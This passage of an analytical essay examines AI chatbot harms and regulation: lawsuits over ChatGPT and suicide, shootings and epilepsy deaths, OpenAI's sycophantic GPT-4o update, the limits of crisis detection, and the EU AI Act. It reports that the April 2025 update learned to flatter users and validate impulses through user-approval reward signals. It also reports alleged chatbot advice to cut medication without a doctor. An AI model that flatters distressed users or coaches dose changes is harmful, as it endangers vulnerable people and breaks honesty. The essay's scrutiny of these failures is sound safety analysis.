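These are allegations and defences, and no court has decided which account is right. The 100 referrals to a crisis line support OpenAI's defence of how ChatGPT behaved, but they weaken its claim that the use was unforeseeable, because they suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the subject of the conversation. The ban in the terms of service also weakens that claim, since a company has to foresee a use before it can ban it. Safety engineers call this kind of use foreseeable misuse, though it may not be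 misuse at all.

Causation is the harder question. Adam might have died even without ChatGPT, or he might have lived if it had ended the conversation or alerted somebody. The court will at least have a word-for-word record, which the patients suing over TruDi lack, but it can't show what he would have done otherwise.

### From one family to nine states

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 California cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', in a single proceeding. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over. It covers only procedure and contains no findings about ChatGPT.

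The plaintiffs who asked for coordination allege that OpenAI fostered dependency through ChatGPT's design, including a memory that stores intimate details, a human-like manner, constant availability and a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that by July lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more.

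One newer case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that he had no history of mental illness, and that over three months ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told a reporter that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). A detector that looks for explicit suicide plans could easily miss a conversation like that.

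On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

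The states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not. Their examples include ChatGPT encouraging suicide and violence and giving dangerous medical advice. They also say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. False advertising could be easier to prove than wrongful death, because the states may not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular person's death. Such a claim also gives OpenAI a reason to promise less, which it could do without making ChatGPT safer.

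### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, about two weeks after Adam Raine's death, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published an unusually frank account of how this happened.

In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who tend to like agreeable answers. The new signal, together with changes to memory and training data, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

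Before release, the update did well in automated tests. Users also liked it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results with the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. It released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

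The A/B test was weak evidence because, like the training, it relied on users' approval. A model that had learned to please people was bound to do well. Users in distress could give a thumbs-up to an answer that put them in danger. The automated tests did not depend on users' approval, but they were not broad or deep enough to catch flattery. Some expert testers sensed that something was wrong, but OpenAI overruled them.

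OpenAI noticed the problem within days of the launch. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Recalls of cars and medical devices are all much slower, but few of them follow a release that reached so many people in two days.

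OpenAI then changed its release gates, the conditions a model must meet before launch:

- Deception, unreliability, hallucination (making things up) and problems of personality can now block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who agree to try them and report problems.
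- OpenAI will announce small updates too, with their known limitations.

The first of these matters most, because it gives weight to the kind of warning that OpenAI had overruled. But OpenAI did not name anyone who could block a launch on that ground, and a tester's doubts are easy to overrule when the other test results are good. Waiting would also have done much less harm than it does with a sepsis alarm, because hardly anyone would have been hurt by getting a friendlier chatbot a few weeks later.

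When OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 in August 2025, its new release checks did not yet cover emotional dependence on the chatbot or conversations with users who show signs of psychosis. That version did badly on both when OpenAI tested for them later.

### What the October 2025 figures measure

OpenAI released an improved version on 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health clinicians. Its announcement and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compare the two versions on deliberately difficult conversations:

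| Share of responses that met OpenAI's standard | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide, new test of over 1,000 conversations | 77% | 91% |
| User expresses an intention to self-harm | 87% | 93% |
| User asks for instructions for self-harm | 81% | 89% |
| Signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 27% | 93% |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 51% | 98% |

In the first row, the failure rate fell from 23 to 9 per cent, a reduction of about three-fifths. The improvement is real, but the comparison probably overstates it somewhat, because OpenAI built several of these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI also set the standard itself and trained the new version to meet it.

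Clinicians do not fully agree on what a good response is. Those rating the same responses agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time, while two people who each approved half the responses at random would agree 50 per cent of the time. A score of 91 per cent therefore measures how well the model follows OpenAI's guidelines, and a good clinician could object to some of the responses that passed.

The tests also do not give a failure rate for ordinary use, as OpenAI points out. It estimates that inadequate responses about suicide and self-harm fell by 65 per cent in real conversations, but it did not publish the rate they fell from, so outsiders cannot tell how many users still get them. If the rate fell from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent, and each of the 1.2 million users had one such conversation a week, 42,000 of them would still get an inadequate response each week. If it fell from 1 per cent to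 0.35 per cent, the number would be 4,200.

Long conversations are a particular concern, because the Raines describe months of them. OpenAI reported more than 95 per cent reliability in a set of difficult long conversations. It announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health in February 2026, but did not give results.

Independent tests have found inconsistent behaviour. In 2025 McBain's team at RAND put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT and two competitors, 100 times each. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, but they did not reliably distinguish between the lower levels of risk. The study predates the October update and used single questions. In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York reported that the crisis message in ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions, appeared unpredictably,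 and less often when the imaginary patient had a specific plan than when the patient had none. OpenAI has since released newer models, and somebody outside the company should repeat both tests on each of them.

### Why most flags are false

OpenAI has to find users in crisis among hundreds of millions of others before it can respond to them. Suppose 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users are at risk, and a detector correctly flags 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. These accuracy figures are invented. The detector would flag 1.08 million people who are at risk and about 8 million who are not, so only about 12 per cent of its flags would be right.

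OpenAI can make the detector stricter, but then it misses more people:

| Invented detector | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct | At risk but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,080,000 | 7,988,000 | 12% | 120,000 |
| Catches 75%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 900,000 | 799,000 | 53% | 300,000 |
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 600,000 | 80,000 | 88% | 600,000 |

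If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the first detector would keep about 19,000 full-time reviewers busy and the third about 1,400.

The right setting depends on what a flag triggers. If ChatGPT only displays the number of a helpline, such as 988 in the United States, a false flag takes up a few seconds of the user's time, so the first detector is good enough. A message to a relative can embarrass or frighten people, and a visit from the police can do much more harm. OpenAI should therefore set a separate threshold for each response.

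A helpline message that appears too often will probably lose its effect, as a sepsis alarm does when it is usually wrong. OpenAI cites more than 100 referrals in Adam Raine's case as evidence of care. By the fiftieth, it would have been reasonable to conclude that they were not working and to try something else.

Some users would be falsely flagged more often than others, because a novelist, a nurse or someone whose brother has died may write about suicide every week. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 per cent could also include false positives. If its method wrongly counted only one user in 2,000, a third of the 1.2 million would not be at risk. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers a lot.

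Missed cases are harder to count, because nobody reviews the conversations that the detector did not flag. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI notes that some risks become clear only over a long conversation, or across several. Scanning all of a user's conversations together will catch more cases, but it requires keeping and analysing more of what people write in private.

### Alerting a friend

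Since May 2026 adults have been able to name somebody whom OpenAI may alert if they seem to be in danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests how to begin.
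3. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and advice on how to talk to the user. It contains no quotations from the chat.

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can get similar alerts. OpenAI introduced these parental controls in September 2025, after the Raines sued.

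Human review makes the alerts much more accurate. Suppose one user in a hundred names a contact, and these 8 million people include 12,000 at risk. The first detector in the table would correctly flag 10,800 of them and wrongly flag about 80,000 others. If reviewers then approved 90 per cent of the correct flags and only 5 per cent of the false ones, about seven in ten alerts would be correct. At five minutes a flag, this would take about 190 full-time reviewers. If OpenAI's "small team" is much smaller than that, its detector must flag fewer people and so miss more of those at risk.

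An hour can also be too long. Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 people in Austria who had survived a suicide attempt. Nearly half said ten minutes or less had passed between the thought of suicide and the attempt. What ChatGPT writes in those minutes matters more than an alert that arrives later, though an alert can still help someone whose crisis lasts for days.

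The privacy objection is that strangers may read a user's most intimate messages. Some users will say less if they know this, and then neither ChatGPT nor a reviewer can help them. The user's contact may also be contributing to the crisis, for example a partner who has become violent. OpenAI addresses much of this by asking for consent in advance, withholding the transcript from the contact, and letting the user remove the contact at any time.

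Consent also limits how many people the feature protects. Someone in despair may not want anyone alerted, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name. OpenAI could invite people to choose a contact when they open an account, while they are well. It should also publish how many alerts it sends, how long each one takes and how often contacts later say they were justified.

### When to alert the police

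In August 2025 OpenAI said that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy. It has a different policy on threats to other people, which two mass shootings have tested.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that the accused, Phoenix Ikner, used information from ChatGPT to plan the attack, including when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate (Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Jones reports that Joshi also says the chatbot neither flagged nor escalated the conversations. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, and Florida has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role.

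OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find online and did not encourage a crime. It has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi argues that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

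The dispute about a duty to warn is over whether ChatGPT more closely resembles a therapist or a librarian. In *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens somebody must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A librarian who hands over a book has no such duty. In its defence, OpenAI treats ChatGPT as something like a librarian. The comparison is plausible when a user asks about opening hours, but less plausible when a user confides in ChatGPT about violence for months.

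People planning attacks are also much harder to find than people at risk of suicide. Suppose that 80 of 800 million users are planning an attack, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other users. It would flag 72 attackers and 8,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred flags would be correct. Sending the police to everyone flagged would be reckless, but about 100 reviewers could investigate all the flags in a week if each took half an hour.

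Before the second shooting, OpenAI had done that review. Its automated system flagged an account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, and about a dozen employees looked at it, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia.

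Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026) wrote that OpenAI had not found the "credible and imminent planning" its rules then required. She said that OpenAI would refer the same account today. It had made the criteria more flexible, because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI had also discovered that the same person had opened a second account, but only after the police named the killer.

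Some of the employees had wanted to call the police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson, the law firm representing the Raines, has an interest in that account. Edelson also reports that OpenAI worried too many referrals would distress young people when officers turned up unannounced. The concern is fair, because a police visit to somebody in a mental health crisis can end badly.

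The ban shows that protecting a company can differ from protecting life. It stopped a customer from breaking OpenAI's rules on that account, but did nothing to protect the people of Tumbler Ridge. Thirty people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued in September 2026. They accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Families of seven other victims had sued in April.

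Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned and how many of their owners went on to hurt somebody. Reporting every such account would have been an obvious precaution if there were 20, but would have sent officers to many harmless people if there were 10,000. OpenAI should publish the number of bans for violence and the number of referrals. It should also let a reviewer who disagrees with a decision not to refer appeal to a named clinician or safety officer who can overrule it.

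### Medical advice and the death of Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy. On 27 October 2026 her parents sued OpenAI over her death from a seizure earlier that year. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive and in effect practised medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

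By 2025 Wan was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, mostly alone at home, and described it as a friend. On an earlier occasion, she asked it whether they could cut her antidepressant pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT replied that she "absolutely" could and called this a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told the *New York Times* that they had never heard the term (Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*). The court has not yet decided what part the advice played in her death. Her seizures had become almost daily around 2021, so her condition was already dangerous before she used ChatGPT.

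In another suit, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

OpenAI's usage policies forbid tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved, but its marketing encourages people to bring health questions to ChatGPT. When it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it announced that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health, and it invited them to connect their medical records. It also stated that the product was not for diagnosis or treatment. Such a disclaimer can help keep a product outside the rules for medical devices, which depend on the maker's stated purpose, but it does little to protect a patient who asks how to change a dose and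 receives a dosing schedule.

Disclaimers only warn users, so OpenAI could add a barrier. A separate program could check each reply for advice to reduce a prescribed medicine, and block it if stopping the medicine suddenly can be dangerous, as with epilepsy drugs. ChatGPT would then explain the danger and help the user write to their doctor or call a pharmacist. Some people without a doctor would lose advice they wanted, but for these drugs that loss seems small compared with the risk. OpenAI would have to test the barrier in many languages, since Wan wrote in Chinese.

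### Tests of triage and evidence of benefit

The Mount Sinai study also tested *triage*, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers gave ChatGPT Health 16 variations of each. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52 per cent of the emergency cases it recommended less urgent care than the doctors did. For some patients in danger of respiratory failure, it suggested seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

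Tests on written cases leave out the user, who may forget a symptom or misread the answer. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. When the researchers entered the full scenario, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases. Participants who described the scenario to a chatbot in their own words identified a relevant condition in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, no better than those who used a search engine or whatever else they normally would. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. But most of the failures arose in the conversation between user and chatbot, so a provider needs to test every new model with ordinary people.

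There is good evidence that AI can help when a professional stays involved. In a 2025 study of almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, clinicians who had an OpenAI model checking their decisions made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The study, which OpenAI helped to run, did not show that patients recovered better. In a trial at Dartmouth College with 210 adults, a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms of depression by 51 per cent on average, a much larger improvement than in the waiting-list group. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary.

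Neither result applies directly to someone using a general chatbot alone at night. Yet that person may have no clinician to ask, and ChatGPT's advice may well lead some people to go to hospital when they would otherwise have stayed at home. Lawsuits provide almost no information about these people, because patients don't sue when a doctor treats their stroke in time. To find out whether the advice helps on balance, researchers could follow users who agree to share their medical records and count both delays in care and early diagnoses.

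### Character.AI after bankruptcy

In November 2025 Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, took a more drastic step than OpenAI and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with those characters. The family of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company in October 2024, in what their lawyers describe as the first wrongful death suit against an AI company in the United States. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the chatbot's output was protected speech, Bloomberg Government reported.

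Excluding minors removes the hazard for them instead of guarding against it, provided that the company can tell who is a minor. Because teenagers lie about their age, the company needs staff and software to keep checking. The exclusion may also send some teenagers to other chatbots, and it does nothing for adults in crisis.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Under the terms described in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running, and the buyer will receive adults' data but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

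Those terms protect teenagers' privacy, but they do not by themselves oblige the buyer to keep teenagers out. The exclusion was a company policy, which a new owner can change. Safeguards also cost money. Fifty reviewers at $80,000 each would cost $4 million a year, an eighth of the purchase price, and an owner who bought a failed business cheaply will look for savings. The staff who know why a filter exists may have left by then. American bankruptcy law often lets a buyer take over assets free of earlier claims, so the earlier lawsuits give the new owner less reason to be careful.

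As a condition of approving the sale, the court could require the buyer to keep the age checks and crisis messages running from the first day, preserve the records of past incidents, and name a person with the authority to shut the service down if the checks or messages fail.

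## The EU AI Act: legal duties for high-risk systems

Character.AI's new owner can drop its age checks because they were only company policy. In the European Union, the Artificial Intelligence Act legally requires some safeguards, but only for high-risk systems. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026. Parts of it already apply, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

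### Two routes into the high-risk class

The European Commission's text of *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies when the AI is a product under certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. This covers lifts and most medical devices that use AI. The second applies when the provider intends the system for a use on the Act's list. The listed areas include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider can claim an exemption from the second route if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment and register the system. Systems that profile people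 do not qualify for this exemption.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, clarified the term *safety component*. A part qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A program that checks the doorway before a lift moves is therefore a safety component, but one that sends lifts to the busiest floors is not, because it only adds convenience.

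For listed uses, the provider's stated purpose determines whether a system is high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, having a person check a system's output does not exempt it from the high-risk class. The Commission was due to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the consultation on its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission) ran until 23 July.

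The Act also sorts product laws into two lists. The high-risk duties apply to products covered by the first list, such as lifts and medical devices, but hardly apply to those covered by the second, such as cars and aircraft. For the second group, the EU has to add similar requirements to each sector's own law. For cars, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does this by amending the laws on vehicle approval.

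| System | Would the high-risk duties apply in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Driverless cars from Uber, Cruise and Waymo, and Tesla's driver assistance | Not directly, because cars come under vehicle law |
| TruDi | Probably, as a medical device that needs an outside assessment |
| A sepsis alarm that a company sells to hospitals | Probably, for the same reason |
| A sepsis alarm that a hospital builds for its own patients | Perhaps not, because device law generally spares it the outside assessment |
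| ChatGPT and Character.AI | No, unless the provider intends them for a listed use |

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* includes a provider's advertising claims in a system's intended purpose, so a disclaimer alone does not determine whether a chatbot is high-risk. Still, the high-risk duties probably would not have covered the crashes in Tempe and Miami or the deaths of Adam Raine and Bowen Wan if they had happened in Europe.

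### One class for hiring tools and surgical robots

The high-risk class covers AI systems that threaten health and safety or fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. A tool that ranks job applicants is therefore subject to the same duties as the AI in a surgical robot.

The main argument for covering both systems under a single law is that they fail in similar ways. The European Parliament and Council list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, weak security and a lack of transparency as risks of AI in any product. A model trained mostly on men's records may reject qualified women in a hiring product and miss sepsis in women in a medical one, and engineers would find both faults by testing the model separately on men's and women's records. A single law also covers industries whose regulators know little about AI, and it lets a company that sells one model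 to several industries keep one set of records.

The argument against giving hiring tools and surgical robots the same legal duties is that their harms differ too much. A death can't be reversed the way a rejected job application can be reopened. Some employers might tolerate a tool that wrongly rejects two good applicants in a hundred, but a robot that cut the wrong tissue in two patients in a hundred would be intolerable. Duties that fit both systems have to use words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", which leave the provider to set numerical limits. The Act also lacks the instruction in NIST's framework to deal with risks to life first. And a robot's manufacturer already has to manage risk under medical device law, so it may have to do similar work twice.

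A common list of duties seems defensible to most engineers, since testing and record-keeping help with either kind of harm. Common limits would not be defensible, and the Act sets none, so much depends on the technical standards for each kind of product.

### A lift, from design to sale

A hypothetical company fits its lifts with a camera and a model that detects whether the doorway is clear. If the model detects nobody, the doors close and the lift moves. A hotel buys one of these lifts in 2029. The company is the provider, the hotel is the deployer, and the hazard is that the lift could move while someone is in the doorway.

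*Article 9*, in the European Commission's text, requires the company to begin with risk management. The company must identify the risks in normal use and in foreseeable misuse, such as a guest holding the doors open with a foot. It must remove or reduce each risk through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and then supply information and any necessary training. The Act makes this order, which engineers already prefer, a legal requirement. The company must also consider children, and test the lift before sale against limits it has set in advance.

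The article requires only that the residual risk be "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who judges or what level is too high, so the company initially decides for itself. It has this discretion even though "technically feasible" sounds stricter than the British ALARP standard because it doesn't mention cost.

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires the company to state the system's accuracy in the instructions and make it resilient to faults and attacks. A company might truthfully state that its model detects 99.99 per cent of people in lift doorways. If 2,000 lifts each close their doors 400 times a day, and someone is in the way once in every 100 closings, the model will miss someone 292 times a year. The company has met its duty to declare the figure, but the guests' safety depends on a second barrier, such as a door edge that reopens on contact. Nolte, Rateike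 and Finck identify further legal shortcomings in this article in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

*Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, notice when they go wrong, overrule them and stop them safely. Human oversight achieves little for the lift, because the doors close in a few seconds and the receptionist is not watching them. Uber's operator similarly had only a fifth of a second after the alert. The article requires only oversight that suits the risk and the setting, so the company should rely on the door edge and not present the receptionist as a safeguard.

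The article has a different weakness when a person does have time to act. It requires the provider to help overseers stay aware that they may trust the machine too much, but not to measure how many failures overseers catch. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a warning that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

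Article 17, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, also requires the company to have a quality management system. The system covers risk management, monitoring, incident reports and record-keeping, and it must set out the responsibilities of managers and staff. A company could use it to name the person who can stop a release, but the article doesn't explicitly require that.

Finally, the independent body that assesses the lift under existing law checks the AI requirements as part of the same procedure. American self-driving software gets no such check before release. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards, and the amended Act keeps that option if the standards also cover all the AI requirements.

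### What the hotel has to do

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the hotel to follow the instructions, monitor the lift, and assign someone with the necessary training and authority to oversee it. The hotel must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the lift is dangerous even when staff use it correctly, the hotel must stop using the lift and tell the company and the authorities.

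Article 26 doesn't require a deployer to test a system locally before using it. That is reasonable for a hotel, which has no expertise in lifts. But it also means a hospital doesn't have to run a silent trial, which would have exposed the flaws in the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short when an injury leads to a dispute. Two years after her stroke, Erin Ralph was still in court trying to find out whether TruDi had contributed to it.

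Some deployers do not know they have duties under the Act. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by an adviser who helps companies prepare for the Act, describes a common belief that compliance is the vendor's job.

### The first death

One evening the lift moves off while a guest is still in the doorway, and he dies. The Act calls this a *serious incident*. The term covers any incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the outcomes in this table. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* sets the deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

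| Outcome | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if it is a widespread infringement |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

It seems odd that the Act gives companies five times as long to report a death as to report a power grid failure. A grid failure can keep hurting people across a whole region, and finding the cause of a death can take time, but a faulty model can kill again the next day in another building. Because companies may send an incomplete report and complete it later, a two-day limit for deaths would have been workable.

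The ten days are an outer limit. This is the full sequence for the lift:

| When | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Hotel | Tell the company, then the authority; stop using the lift if it may be dangerous |
| As soon as it suspects that the system caused the death, and within 10 days | Company | Report to the authority in the country where the guest died |
| Without delay after reporting | Company | Investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault |
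| Within 7 days of receiving the report | Authority | Take appropriate measures, which can include a recall |
| Immediately | Authority | Notify the European Commission |

While it investigates, the company must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This rule is useful for software because an overnight update could erase the version that killed the guest. The company doesn't have to wait for permission, so the rule need not delay a fix.

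Even if everyone meets the deadlines, 17 days can pass before the authority acts, and the other 1,999 lifts may be running the same model. Another article requires a provider to correct, disable or recall a system at once if it has reason to think the system breaches the Act, but the provider makes that judgement first. Cruise's chief executive considered a similar question and called the crash an "edge case".

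A near miss does not count as a serious incident. If the lift had started a month earlier and another guest had jumped clear, nobody would have had to report it. Similarly, Waymo's cars could pass school buses without appearing in the federal crash data. The company's post-market monitoring under Article 72 should catch such events. This monitoring needs a written plan, but the 2026 amendments dropped the compulsory template for it, and the Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish a voluntary one.

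If the company had made infusion pumps instead, it would have had to report the death under medical device law, which has its own ten-day limit. Under the AI Act, manufacturers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights. This spares them a second report, but anyone who uses the AI Act's incident reports to count deaths will miss those that involve medical devices. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, nearly two months after the final version was due. The draft does not cover incidents that providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report.

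### Why the duties start later

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments did not directly postpone the duties to monitor systems and report incidents. But those duties cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines high-risk systems doesn't apply until the new dates.

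The European Parliament and Council explain the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance unduly expensive. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also cites the wish to have standards and guidance in place first. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as a way to support companies while keeping the law's main provisions.

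One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has since been published, in July 2026, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply, but only once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, as the law firm CMS explains in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* (CMS). Work on other standards continues. EN 18286 covers how a company organises itself, so it doesn't set a limit on how many people in doorways the lift company's model may miss.

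Medical devices stay on the first list, but by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already protects people at least as well as the Act, so that manufacturers can skip the overlapping duties. Machinery, such as factory robots, moved to the second list. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, neither law might apply these requirements to a robot that injures a worker.

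Systems already on sale get a further exemption. If the company sells a single lift of a given model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives a company a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. If engineers later found that the model overlooks small children, redesigning it to fix this could make all the new duties apply at once. Existing product law would still forbid the company to ignore the fault, but the company might choose a smaller fix than the hazard warranted.

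In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay leaves those demands in place. A patient or a lift passenger could instead object that they must wait another year for protection because public bodies were late.

Some delay was reasonable, because without standards or working authorities, companies would have produced many documents that nobody was equipped to check. But a company doesn't need a technical standard to report a death, so the EU could have started incident reporting on the original dates and used the first reports to decide which standards were most urgent.

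### When compliance replaces safety

Breaches of most of these duties can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fine is for the breach rather than for any death, a company with complete records may owe nothing under the Act when its lift kills a guest, while a company that has hurt nobody may owe millions for missing documents. The Act therefore gives a manager who thinks only about the company's money a new reason to keep the documents in order, but only an indirect reason to protect guests.

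Complete safety documentation can still fail to protect people. A Royal Air Force Nimrod had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. The people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, and treated the work largely as paperwork.

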